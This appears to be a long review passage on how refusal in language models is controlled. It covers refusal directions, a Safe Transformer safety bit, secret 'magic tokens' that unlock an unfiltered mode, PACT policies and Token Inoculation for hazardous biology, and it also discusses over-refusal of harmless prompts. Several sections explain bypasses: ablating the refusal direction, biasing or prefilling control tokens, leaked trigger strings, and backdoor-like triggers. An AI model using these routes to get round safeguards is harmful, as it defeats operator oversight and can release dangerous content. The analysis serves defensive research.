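Distinct directions for different kinds of refusal don't necessarily allow each kind to be controlled separately. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in assistants without refusal tokens. To find the direction for each kind, they averaged the model's internal state over 32 prompts it should decline, then subtracted the average over 32 harmless prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

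Yet steering along any of these directions had almost the same effect. As the steering got stronger, the model refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy, asked for missing details or changed the subject. Joad and colleagues steered every prompt the same way, whereas Alagharu and colleagues let a classifier choose how to steer each one. This suggests that the improvement in the table comes more from the classifier than from having a separate direction for each category, although the two groups also used different models.

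Removing a direction was more selective than adding one. Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction r from the internal state x at every layer by replacing x with x − (x · r)r. Safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in CoCoNot's other four categories. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports similar selectivity for two categories in Gemma-2-9B, where switching off the internal features for one category reduced refusals in that category. A person with the model's parameters could therefore remove its safety refusals and leave much of its other refusal behaviour in place.

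The direction also depends on the examples used to find it. *Refusal Steering* (2025) tried to remove political refusals from Qwen3-Next-80B, which declined 92.4% of prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Comparing simple averages worked when the prompts could be clearly divided into refused and answered. With a broader and more varied set, two such averaging methods left refusal rates of 58.8% and 67.1%. Methods that also took a neutral reference point from the data generalised better.

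### Safe Transformer's explicit bit

A refusal token is part of the output, and researchers have to search for the directions after training. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built the decision into the network as a single bit, s, that anyone with access to the model's internals can read or set. They inserted a new module halfway through the layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and trained it in two stages.

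1. Learn to set the bit. The module reads the whole prompt and computes a score, z₀. If z₀ is above zero, s is 1, meaning safe, and otherwise s is 0. The training data held 18,000 safe prompts and 18,000 unsafe ones.
2. Learn to obey the bit. The researchers took 9,000 harmless prompts and paired each with a helpful answer under s = 1 and with a stock refusal under s = 0. As in Tuan and colleagues' data, the prompt alone did not determine the reply.

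They tested the result on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones.

| Setting | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0.0% | 100% |
| Model sets the bit | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The bit controls the reply almost perfectly, but the model is bad at setting it. It refused two thirds of the harmless prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). This is largely because the safe training prompts were everyday instructions and the unsafe ones came from a dataset about harm, so the module could tell them apart by topic or vocabulary. It separated held-out prompts of the same kind almost perfectly but failed on harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Pairing each prompt with two replies taught the model what the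 bit does, but the model also needed contrasting prompts to learn when to use it.

Adjusting the threshold might not fix such a model, because a refusal threshold is useful only when the model gives borderline prompts intermediate probabilities. On the held-out prompts, z₀ averaged about 17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones, which correspond to probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If the harmless XSTest prompts also scored around −14, an operator would have to move the threshold very far to get them answered, and the model would then answer many harmful prompts too.

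The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of 0 to 0.7%, but this excludes one test, in which attacks that added a suffix to the prompt succeeded 18.6 to 20.4% of the time. The average over all the tests was about 2.2%, compared with 24.1% for the original model. That is a large improvement, but a model that refuses most borderline requests will score well on any test of attacks. The new module also reduced the score on school maths problems from 36.1% to 24.0%.

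With the bit set to 1, the model refused 39.0% of the harmful prompts, close to the original model's 42.0%, presumably because the second training stage contained no harmful prompts with helpful answers. The override therefore removed the added protection but left the weak refusals from Meta's training.

### Who can reach the dial

In a hosted service, the serving software applies the threshold. Users don't see it and can affect the decision only through their wording, unless the API gives them other controls. Some APIs let callers raise or lower a chosen token's score before the software converts scores into probabilities. If callers can do this to the refuse token, subtracting 5 from its score would reduce a refusal probability of 99% to about 40%, and the model would answer at a threshold of 0.5. If an API lets callers write the beginning of the reply, they could also supply the respond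 token themselves. An operator has to prevent callers from adjusting the scores of these tokens or inserting them into the reply.

The operator can also force the refuse token on every request, which resembles the refusing mode of the "magic tokens" that switch a model between behaviours. More commonly, operators are under pressure to reduce refusals. Customers complain about false refusals, while people hurt by a harmful answer may never learn where it came from. An operator who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will tend to raise it, which makes the model refuse less, so it makes sense to remeasure refusals of harmful and disguised requests after every change.

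Alagharu and colleagues studied an open-weight model that is on Hugging Face with its category tokens. Anyone who runs it can ban those tokens, start each reply with the respond token or reverse the steering vectors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that setting their bit to 1 bypasses its protection. They consider this acceptable for research because it requires direct access to the model's internals, but say that deployed systems would need access controls on the bit.

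## Secret tokens that switch a model between safe, unfiltered and refusing modes

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to behave in three ways, each triggered by a secret string, or "magic token", in the system prompt. One string produces constructive replies, another refusals, and the third unfiltered replies, including harmful ones. Their training deliberately included helpful answers to harmful prompts, which Feng and colleagues never used.

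The researchers, who work at Qiyuan Tech in Beijing, intended each mode for a different use. The public gets the constructive mode. A moderation filter can switch the model to the refusing mode when a request looks dangerous. The unfiltered mode is for the company's red team, which attacks the model to find its weaknesses. The only purpose of the red team's control token is to elicit responses that the model withholds by default.

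### Three replies to every prompt

The training data came from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers then trained on its own replies.

1. Write three replies. For each prompt, Qwen3-8B got a safety policy and an instruction to write a lawful and helpful reply, a reply that ignores safety, and a refusal, all at once. The instruction described the task as internal research and told the model never to refuse it.
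2. Attach a string. The researchers put one of three random eight-character strings in the system prompt, depending on the kind of reply.
3. Fine-tune once. They mixed these examples with ordinary conversations and ran a single round of supervised fine-tuning.

They used about 11,000 English prompts and 16,500 Chinese ones. Every prompt appeared with all three strings, so only the string indicated which reply would follow. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of contrast created unintended triggers.

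### What each string brings out

The company's own classifier gave each reply a score s of 0 for a safety violation, 1 for a refusal and 2 for a safe and constructive answer. The overall score for n replies is

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / 2n

A model that refuses everything scores 50%, but so does one that answers half the prompts constructively and half harmfully, so the shares of each kind of reply are more informative than the score. The table gives the averages for the English model on five test sets.

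| Mode | Constructive | Refusal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the harmful share was 87% in the unfiltered mode and zero in the constructive one.

Si and colleagues' XSTest figures suggest that the unfiltered mode gave harmful replies to about a third of harmless prompts, although they write that it mostly stays safe on harmless questions. Half of all 450 prompts drew harmful replies, as did 71% of the 200 harmful prompts, which leaves about 83 harmful replies to the 250 harmless ones. The rate would probably be lower for everyday questions, because XSTest's harmless prompts are written to resemble harmful ones.

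### Attacks and the comparison with preference training

In constructive mode, the model scored 3.8% lower on S-Eval's jailbreak prompts than on its plain risky prompts. Existing open models, including the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored an average of 21.5% lower on the jailbreaks.

However, those models were not trained on this safety data. A fairer comparison is with versions of Qwen3-8B that the researchers fine-tuned on the constructive replies, with or without further preference training (DPO). The table gives the safety scores.

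| Training | English average | English jailbreaks | Chinese average | Chinese jailbreaks (S-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 69.1 | 73.7 | 64.5 |
| Constructive replies, written alone | 77.6 | 75.9 | 66.6 | 60.7 |
| Constructive replies, written with the other two | 93.0 | 91.4 | 89.1 | 79.2 |
| The same, then DPO | 97.6 | 97.8 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Magic tokens, constructive mode | 97.6 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

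Magic tokens matched DPO on the English average, did slightly worse on English jailbreaks and did better in Chinese. They save a stage of training but are not clearly safer. Most of the English gain came from better training data, before any token was involved. Constructive replies made much better training data when Qwen3-8B wrote them alongside a harmful reply and a refusal, perhaps because the contrast made clear what to avoid.

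Classifiers other than the company's also support the result. In a later test, three open safety classifiers voted on each reply and classified 92.9% of the constructive mode's replies to WildJailbreak as safe, compared with 31.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

Si and colleagues also measured how far apart the modes are at the first token of the reply. For each reply, they took the raw scores the model gave to every possible first token. They then calculated a, the average distance to replies of the same kind, and b, the average distance to the nearest other kind:

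separation = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all replies can range from −1 to 1. It was 0.131 for the English model with its three modes pooled and 0.033 for the original Qwen3-8B. A value of 0.131 means that a reply was roughly 13% closer to its own kind than to the nearest other kind. This separation is modest, and the comparison favours the new model because the researchers measured the others in a single mode. They present the separation as evidence of robustness, but the DPO model resisted English jailbreaks better even though its value was −0.013.

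### No string, or the wrong one

The researchers tested the bilingual version of their model with a random string and with no system prompt at all.

| System prompt | English average | Chinese average | English jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive string | 97.5 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
| None | 94.0 | 91.5 | 87.4 |
| Random string | 90.8 | 88.3 | 83.4 |

So the model doesn't switch to the unfiltered mode when the string is missing or wrong. Si and colleagues attribute this to behaviour inherited from Qwen3-8B, but these scores are far above Qwen3-8B's own, so the fine-tuning must have helped too.

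Using a wrong string was still worse than using none, but the combined score doesn't show how much worse. The paper doesn't break the score down, so 83.4 on jailbreaks could mean that 17% of the replies were harmful, or that none were harmful and a third were refusals.

It also includes no test of strings that nearly match the secret token. A password check rejects a string with one wrong character, but a language model may respond to a similar one. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt often brought back the bad behaviour. A random string is much less likely to come close to the token, but a partly leaked one might.

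### Whether hiding the string is enough

The server inserts the string, and users never see it. According to Si and colleagues, this prevents users from switching on the unfiltered mode through prompt injection (inserting unauthorized instructions into the model's input). Guessing the string is impractical because there are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight lower-case letters and digits. Trying them all at a million a day would take more than 7,000 years.

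The researchers did not test what happens when a user types the correct string into a message. The string might have a weaker effect there than in the system prompt. If it doesn't, the method's safety depends entirely on keeping the string secret.

A user who tricks the model into repeating its system prompt would normally get only the constructive string, which is harmless. Leaks from inside the company are more dangerous because they could expose the unfiltered string, which appears in about 22,000 examples in the English training set. It may also appear in server logs, and red-team members may know it.

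Replacing a leaked secret string means retraining the model, whereas a company can change an ordinary password in minutes. Until the model is retrained, the operator could block the string in users' messages. It would be safer for ordinary access-control software to check who is asking and insert the string itself, so that even the red team never handles it. Keeping the unfiltered behaviour in a separate internal model would remove the risk to the public service, but it would add the cost of running several models, which the method is meant to avoid.

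Secrecy offers even less protection once someone can download the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that identifies only one token of a trigger phrase, but does so from the fine-tuned parameters, without running the model or knowing that a trigger exists. A developer can defeat the method by training the model to evade it. In one test of such training, the method found the trigger in none of 16 cases.

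A Microsoft scanner tries to extract memorised training examples from a model and looks for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 models with a trigger for a fixed output and none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The unfiltered mode resembles this harder case because its output also varies with the prompt. An attacker with access to the model's parameters may not need the string, since further fine-tuning can remove refusals directly.

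Si, Sun and colleagues withheld the full model because of its unfiltered mode, rather than rely on secrecy, and released a variant, TinyR1-Safety-8B, without that mode. According to *LLMs Safety Control*, users of the variant choose a mode with a plain English line in the system prompt. One line, for requests unrelated to safety, asks the model to follow instructions strictly.

That line doesn't mention harm, but it removes most of the protection. Across six safety tests, the variant gave safe replies 96.7% of the time in its constructive mode and 62.4% of the time in its adherence mode. The original Qwen3-8B did so 70.8% of the time. The adherence mode is the closest thing in this work to a request for quality, and anyone who downloads the model can select it.

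### Declared modes and backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. The unfiltered string fits that description. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design and explicitly calls its key a backdoor trigger. The key is made of ten random tokens, which authorised users put in the system prompt to unlock restricted knowledge, such as medical information.

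Si and colleagues reject the comparison with sleeper agents, which are models that turn harmful at a covert signal, because their strings are, they argue, explicit instructions for secure, auditable environments, and the developers have declared the harmful mode. The distinction has some practical value, because a developer can test and guard a mode it knows about. But the researchers also advertise the switching as "stealthy", and users of a hosted service can learn of the mode only if the company tells them.

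*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) agrees that intent and governance decide whether a trigger is a threat. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained four open models to respond to triggers with useful behaviour, such as refusing or writing in a polite style. After training on 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without, the models showed the intended behaviour 97% of the time with the trigger and less than 2% of the time without it. For two of the models, 10 to 20 triggered examples were nearly enough, and training a model took a few minutes.

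An employee could presumably add an undeclared unfiltered mode just as easily. An auditor can test every string on the company's list, but that doesn't rule out others. Li and colleagues call for tools that find the triggers in a model and compare them with the declared policies.

Later training does not reliably remove a trigger. Triggers often survived further fine-tuning on general instructions, though fine-tuning on code weakened some of them. A model can still be made to give harmful replies if the trigger for them survives, and it loses protection if a trigger for refusals fades.

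### Safety settings in plain language

Magic tokens relax all restrictions at once. Two other designs let an operator relax some and keep the rest.

| Design | Who can relax safety | What they can relax | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic tokens | Whoever controls the system prompt | Everything at once | Secrecy of the string |
| Controllable safety alignment | Approved customers | Any risks the provider accepts | Review of the written settings |
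| PACT | Whoever writes the user policy | Risks outside a fixed list | Training to put the fixed list first |

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which customers describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language. A game studio, for example, might allow threats, blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. The provider reviews and edits the description, puts it in the system prompt and gives the customer's users access only to the adapted model.

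To train such a model, Zhang and colleagues sorted risks into eight categories and wrote settings that allowed different combinations. They gave each candidate reply 0.1 penalty points for each allowed risk it contained, 1 for failing to address the request and 3 for each forbidden risk. A useful reply with one allowed risk therefore ranks above a refusal, which ranks above any reply with a forbidden risk. They then trained the model on pairs of replies with different penalties, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

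The baseline was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, given the same written settings and five examples. On settings that allowed categories absent from the training data, the share of replies that were helpful and within the rules rose from 20.2% for this baseline to 42.8%. The share that were helpful but broke the rules also rose, from 3.0% to 8.0%. On 200 prompts that specialists wrote for five realistic customers, a human judge found that 77% of replies were helpful and within the rules, and 8% were helpful but broke them.

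The model did as well as the original on four general safety tests, with 98.7% safe replies. But those tests used an ordinary system prompt and did not cover permissive settings.

A reviewer can read written settings and see exactly what they permit, but anyone can write them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users might inject false settings through their messages, and suggest that the model also be trained to rank the system prompt above the user's text. They report no test of forged settings. Someone running the model on their own machine could skip the review and allow all eight categories.

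### A fixed list above the user's policy

In February 2026, the magic-token group criticised its own earlier design for applying one mode to everything in a deployment. A medical assistant, for example, should discuss drugs but never help with weapons. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, propose a system called PACT with two levels of policy. Before it replies, the model works through them in writing:

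1. Check the request against the global policy, a list of grave risks such as child exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. If one applies, refuse or steer the user towards something safe, and stop there.
2. Otherwise, check the user policy, which can name further risks and say whether to comply, redirect or refuse for each.
3. Reply accordingly.

The global policy is part of the training and can never lead to "comply". The researchers included examples in which the settings would have permitted a grave risk, and trained the model to refuse anyway.

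PACT followed permissive user policies much better than other models did. The researchers scored each reply from −1 to 1, with positive scores for helpful replies that were safe or permitted and negative scores for helpful replies that broke the rules. On requests that the user policy allowed, PACT averaged 0.885, compared with 0.541 for the next best model. Removing the written check lowered PACT's average over permitted and restricted requests from 0.557 to 0.234.

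PACT did not always enforce the fixed list, although its design implies that it would. On the specialists' prompts from Zhang and colleagues, PACT replied safely to 83.3% of the requests that the customer's settings allowed but the global policy covered. This sample was small, since the global policy applied to only about 7% of requests. On the PACT group's own larger test, the figure was 99.4%.

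These percentages cover only requests in which the check found a grave risk. If the model misses the risk, the request passes to the user policy, which may permit it. The researchers warn that an attacker could cause such errors by manipulating the classification or the written reasoning. They also want institutions to audit user policies, because an operator could use "comply" to bypass safeguards for any risk not on the fixed list.

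## Dangerous knowledge tied to a token that users never receive

PACT refuses requests on its fixed list whoever sends them, so a vaccine researcher may get the same refusal as someone planning an attack. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes treating the two differently through Token Inoculation, which trains a model to refuse questions about hazardous biology unless the reply begins with a special token. Everyone uses the same model, but the provider inserts the token only for approved users.

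The method concerns dual-use knowledge, which can serve both medicine and weapons. It comes from inoculation prompting, but the provider keeps the training label for later use.

### Marking hazardous sentences

The researchers, who work at the South Korean internet company NAVER, started with models already trained as assistants, such as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They continued pretraining these models on 10,000 general documents and 5,000 biology papers on dual-use topics. They put the token before each sentence in the papers that a simple scorer rated as hazardous.

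1. Collect examples. Keyword searches found 1,000 sentences about manipulating organisms, with words such as "recombinant" and "CRISPR", and 1,000 about clinical matters, with words such as "patients" and "surveillance".
2. Find the difference. A small model turned each sentence s into a list of numbers, e(s), that represents its meaning. The researchers subtracted the clinical average from the manipulation average and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction d.
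3. Score every sentence. The hazard score is e(s) · d, which is higher the more a sentence resembles the manipulation examples.
4. Apply a threshold. Sentences with a score of 0.15 or more got the token, which was 40.5% of those in the biology papers.

With a threshold of −0.10, 86% of the sentences get the token. The finished model then answers only 4.1% of hazardous questions correctly, but its accuracy in virology falls from 53.6% to 24.3% because it has learned to treat much of ordinary biology as hazardous. With a threshold of 0.25, 25% of the sentences get the token, and the model still answers 40.7% of hazardous questions correctly.

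The score measures resemblance to laboratory work, which is only loosely related to danger. In a paper about treating a patient with multiple sclerosis, it marked the engineered virus used in the therapy and a sentence declaring a patent in the conflict-of-interest statement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge such errors and think a language model could judge sentences better, but running one over a whole pretraining dataset would be expensive.

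The model learns to predict the text after the token but not the token itself, because training skips the loss at that position. If the model learned to write the token, it could unlock the dangerous knowledge itself. Maini and colleagues needed their model to predict the hazard tag, because their search works only if it does. Even when training skips the loss, the model could still write the token, so an operator would be wise to set the token's probability to zero, as Korbak and colleagues did with "bad".

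### Answering and refusing the same questions

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the hazardous material, and the researchers put the token directly before each correct answer. They also included 500 of the same questions without the token, each paired with a refusal. Another 7,089 examples of ordinary chat and easy questions helped preserve the model's general abilities.

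The token starts as a hazard token and also becomes a kind of goal token, because correct answers follow it. It is designed to bring out what refusal training teaches the model to withhold.

Near the model's last layer, adding the token lowered the raw score of "Sorry" by 5.5 and raised that of "virus" by 2.5. A drop of 5.5 makes "Sorry" about 245 times less likely relative to a word whose score stays the same.

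### Results on hazardous and harmless questions

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in biological attacks. Without the token, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. Its average on the biology, virology and non-science parts of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Accuracy on virology alone, the subject closest to WMDP-Bio, fell from 53.6% to 48.2%.

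Ordinary refusal training, with no token in either stage, also made accuracy on hazardous questions collapse, but it halved the virology score. A third version, with the token only in fine-tuning, kept its virology score but still answered far more hazardous questions than the full method. Practice at answering hazardous questions after the token therefore seems to protect related knowledge, while marking sentences in pretraining makes the refusals stronger.

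Lee and colleagues combine the two goals in one score:

safety = 1 − hazardous accuracy after training / hazardous accuracy before

utility = virology accuracy after training / virology accuracy before

combined score = 2 × safety × utility / (safety + utility)

For Qwen2.5-14B, safety is 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.774 and utility is 48.2/53.6 = 0.899, so the combined score is 0.83. The next best method, RMU, scored 0.688. RMU is a form of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

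Very different models can get the same combined score, so an operator needs to see both parts of it. A model gets 0.67 if it refuses every hazardous question but loses half its virology accuracy, and also if it keeps all of that accuracy but still answers half as many hazardous questions correctly as before.

The safety part also makes a misleading comparison between refusal and unlearning. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, and the token model scores lower only because refusals count as wrong answers. The researchers describe RMU's 22.9% as insufficient suppression, although it is slightly below chance.

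In a separate test in chat format, the token model refused 86.0% of hazardous questions and answered 10.5% correctly, so it was right on three quarters of those it answered. An attacker could therefore trust most of its answers, whereas guesses would teach them nothing.

WMDP-Bio scores also overstate what models know. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so part of the original 79.2% may reflect clues in the wording.

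### Other models, cybersecurity and written answers

Token Inoculation had the best combined score on all five models tested. On Microsoft's Phi4-14B, it reduced accuracy on hazardous material from 75.8% to 22.1%, with a combined score of 0.794. Its combined score on Llama 3.1 8B was lower, at 0.639. On that model, the token did not become linked to the hazardous material until the researchers set its starting values to the average of those for words such as "virus" and "toxin".

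They also applied the method to cybersecurity. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 49.5% to 10.9%, but accuracy on ordinary computer security fell from 83.0% to 69.0%, a larger loss than in virology. This happened even though they added harmless security material to both stages of training, because defensive and offensive knowledge are so similar.

Choosing the right letter is much easier than explaining a procedure, so Lee and colleagues also trained and tested Qwen2.5-14B on one-sentence answers. Marking about 64.5% of the sentences worked best, though marking made less difference than it had with multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that written answers already teach the model a lot about the subject during fine-tuning, so the marks add less. A threshold chosen with multiple-choice questions may therefore be wrong for a chatbot.

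### Does a model need the knowledge in order to refuse?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it understands what it is refusing. To test this, they measured refusal selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions

A model scores 0 if it refuses virology and hazardous questions equally often, and 1 if it refuses only the hazardous ones. In the chat test, the model refused 25.9% of virology questions and 86.0% of hazardous ones, for a score of 0.70.

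They took one model after the first stage and fine-tuned it in separate runs, varying only the share of correct answers after the token. They did five runs at each of five levels, from 30% to 100% correct, and excluded one outlier. Models that answered more of the hazardous questions correctly with the token also tended to refuse more selectively without it, with a rank correlation of 0.54. With 30% correct answers, selectivity ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, and with 75% or more it was mostly between 0.55 and 0.70.

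The correlation was 0.68 over 15 runs when answers were about 84 words long. With one-sentence answers, the trend was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

This experiment gives limited support for keeping hazardous knowledge in a model, because it included no model that had never learned the material. All the models had the same pretraining. The experiment varied whether fine-tuning rewarded correct answers, and wrong answers may just have made the two modes less distinct.

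Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made that comparison, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and used a classifier to find medical tokens in the training data. In one version, they replaced these tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. They then taught the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests.

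The model without medical knowledge refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to notice unfamiliar words. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so the filtering method also matters.

Their filtered models were poor at telling neurology texts from texts on infectious disease. Such a model can refuse a whole field it doesn't know, but it may be unable to refuse one part and discuss another. Lee and colleagues want a model to make that finer distinction, between hazardous biology and ordinary virology. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on how much of a field the developer is willing to lose.

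O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests. They suspect that models need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but that this doesn't hold for precise scientific facts. Lee and colleagues cite Maini and colleagues' pretraining experiments and the work on toxic training data to support keeping hazardous knowledge. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, that evidence has little bearing on biology.

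### Where the token has to be

The table shows the chat-format results for Qwen2.5-14B with the token in different places.

| Place of the token | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Hazardous questions refused | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply, inserted by the provider | 80.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No token | 10.5% | 86.0% | 25.9% |
| End of the user's question | 8.2% | 88.8% | 38.0% |
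| End of the user's question, split into five ordinary tokens | 2.3% | 97.3% | 77.7% |

Typing the token into a question made the model refuse slightly more often, because it had learned to associate the token with hazardous material, but in its training examples the token enabled answers only when it appeared in the reply. When the tokenizer split the typed string, the model refused even more, though it also refused most harmless virology questions. Those extra refusals hardly matter for honest users, who have no reason to type the string.

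Someone could presumably hide the token in a web page so that an assistant refuses to discuss the page, unless the operator removes the string or the tokenizer splits it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.2% of non-science questions when the token came at the end of the question. Splitting the string reduced this to 21.8%. Qwen2.5-14B hardly refused such questions in either case.

An attacker who controls the start of the reply could put the token directly before the answer, where it always appeared in fine-tuning. The test of typed tokens doesn't cover this case, but the first row of the table does. With the token in that position, the model refused nothing and did as well on hazardous questions as before fine-tuning. Some of that accuracy may come from practice with the format, since accuracy on non-science questions rose from 79.4% to 89.1%.

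As with the respond token, callers could insert this token themselves if the operator let them write the start of the reply and the tokenizer recognised the token. Anthropic's API documentation calls writing the start of the reply "prefill" and says that models that don't support it return an error.

Splitting the token might prevent this, but Lee and colleagues tested the split string only inside the question. They also don't report testing a reply that starts with ordinary words such as "The correct answer is". Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the start of its reply, so such an opening might work without any control token. An operator would be safest to disable prefill for these models.

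If the operator controls the start of every reply, it matters little whether users know the token, whereas the magic tokens may depend on secrecy. The operator still has to decide which users to approve, and a stolen approved account would give the thief full access.

Lee and colleagues tested only simple insertion of the token, and their tests did not cover people who have the model's parameters. They warn that the method needs to be tested against attackers who adapt to it before anyone treats it as a robust security measure.

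### Keeping the knowledge or removing it

The strongest evidence for removal concerns those excluded attackers. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

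Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. With their best filter, a model with 1.8 billion parameters understood medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data as for a model treated with RMU.

But removal isn't permanent, and O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not much training. They expect good training data to be the harder thing to obtain, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions that some dual-use abilities of Evo 2, a model of DNA, improved after researchers fine-tuned it on the viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data.

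A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. Further safety training reduced this effect, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. An assistant with web search could therefore regain some of what the filter removed, although its user could presumably find the same pages.

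Many people have a good reason to use the knowledge, which is the case for keeping it in the model. A filter takes it away from everyone, including vaccine researchers, and may also remove useful material. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter discarded 8.4% of pretraining documents. If the developer later changes the definition of "hazardous", a filtered model needs new pretraining, whereas Lee and colleagues could start from a finished model and 15,000 documents. A key can also protect information that a general filter wouldn't target. In Liu and colleagues' SudoLM, the model's owner can choose which private information the key unlocks.

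O'Brien and colleagues partly answer the argument about legitimate users. A provider could remove dual-use knowledge from the model and give trusted users access to a database of it. The model could then use text from the database in its prompt. But looking up facts may not replace a broad understanding of a field, and their test covered only questions that a single abstract could answer.

The choice between removing dangerous knowledge and putting it behind a token depends mainly on who will hold the parameters. Removal is better for a model that anyone can download, because a token offers almost no protection there. For a hosted model, a token is an easy way to serve two groups of users if some leakage is acceptable. About one hazardous question in ten still got a correct answer without the token. That may be tolerable for general virology but not for the few facts that would most help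 someone build a weapon. A developer could filter out those facts and put the rest behind a token.

A third option is to store the knowledge in a separate part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but updates the shared parameters only half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. The provider can then switch modules on for approved users and leave them off for everyone else.

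With 800 million parameters, this model performed about as well as separately filtered models, using a fifth of their total training compute. It was also less affected by missing labels. When half the training data had no subject label, the model with its modules off predicted text on the withheld subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model at 85%, because the filter missed the unlabelled hazardous text.

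A prompt can't bring out knowledge from a module that takes no part in the computation. With Token Inoculation, by contrast, the knowledge is present in every conversation and only trained behaviour holds it back. The developer can also delete the modules before releasing the model's parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which uses a similar method, also proposes keeping one version for trusted users and another without the dangerous knowledge. But it tested only models with 64 and 254 million parameters, on harmless stand-ins such as Spanish.

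Hazardous and useful knowledge are hardest to separate where they overlap most, which is also where Lee and colleagues' scorer makes mistakes. Roland and colleagues warn that in such cases it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. They trained models with up to 5 billion parameters but did not turn any into assistants, so they don't know whether later instruction or refusal training would preserve the separation.
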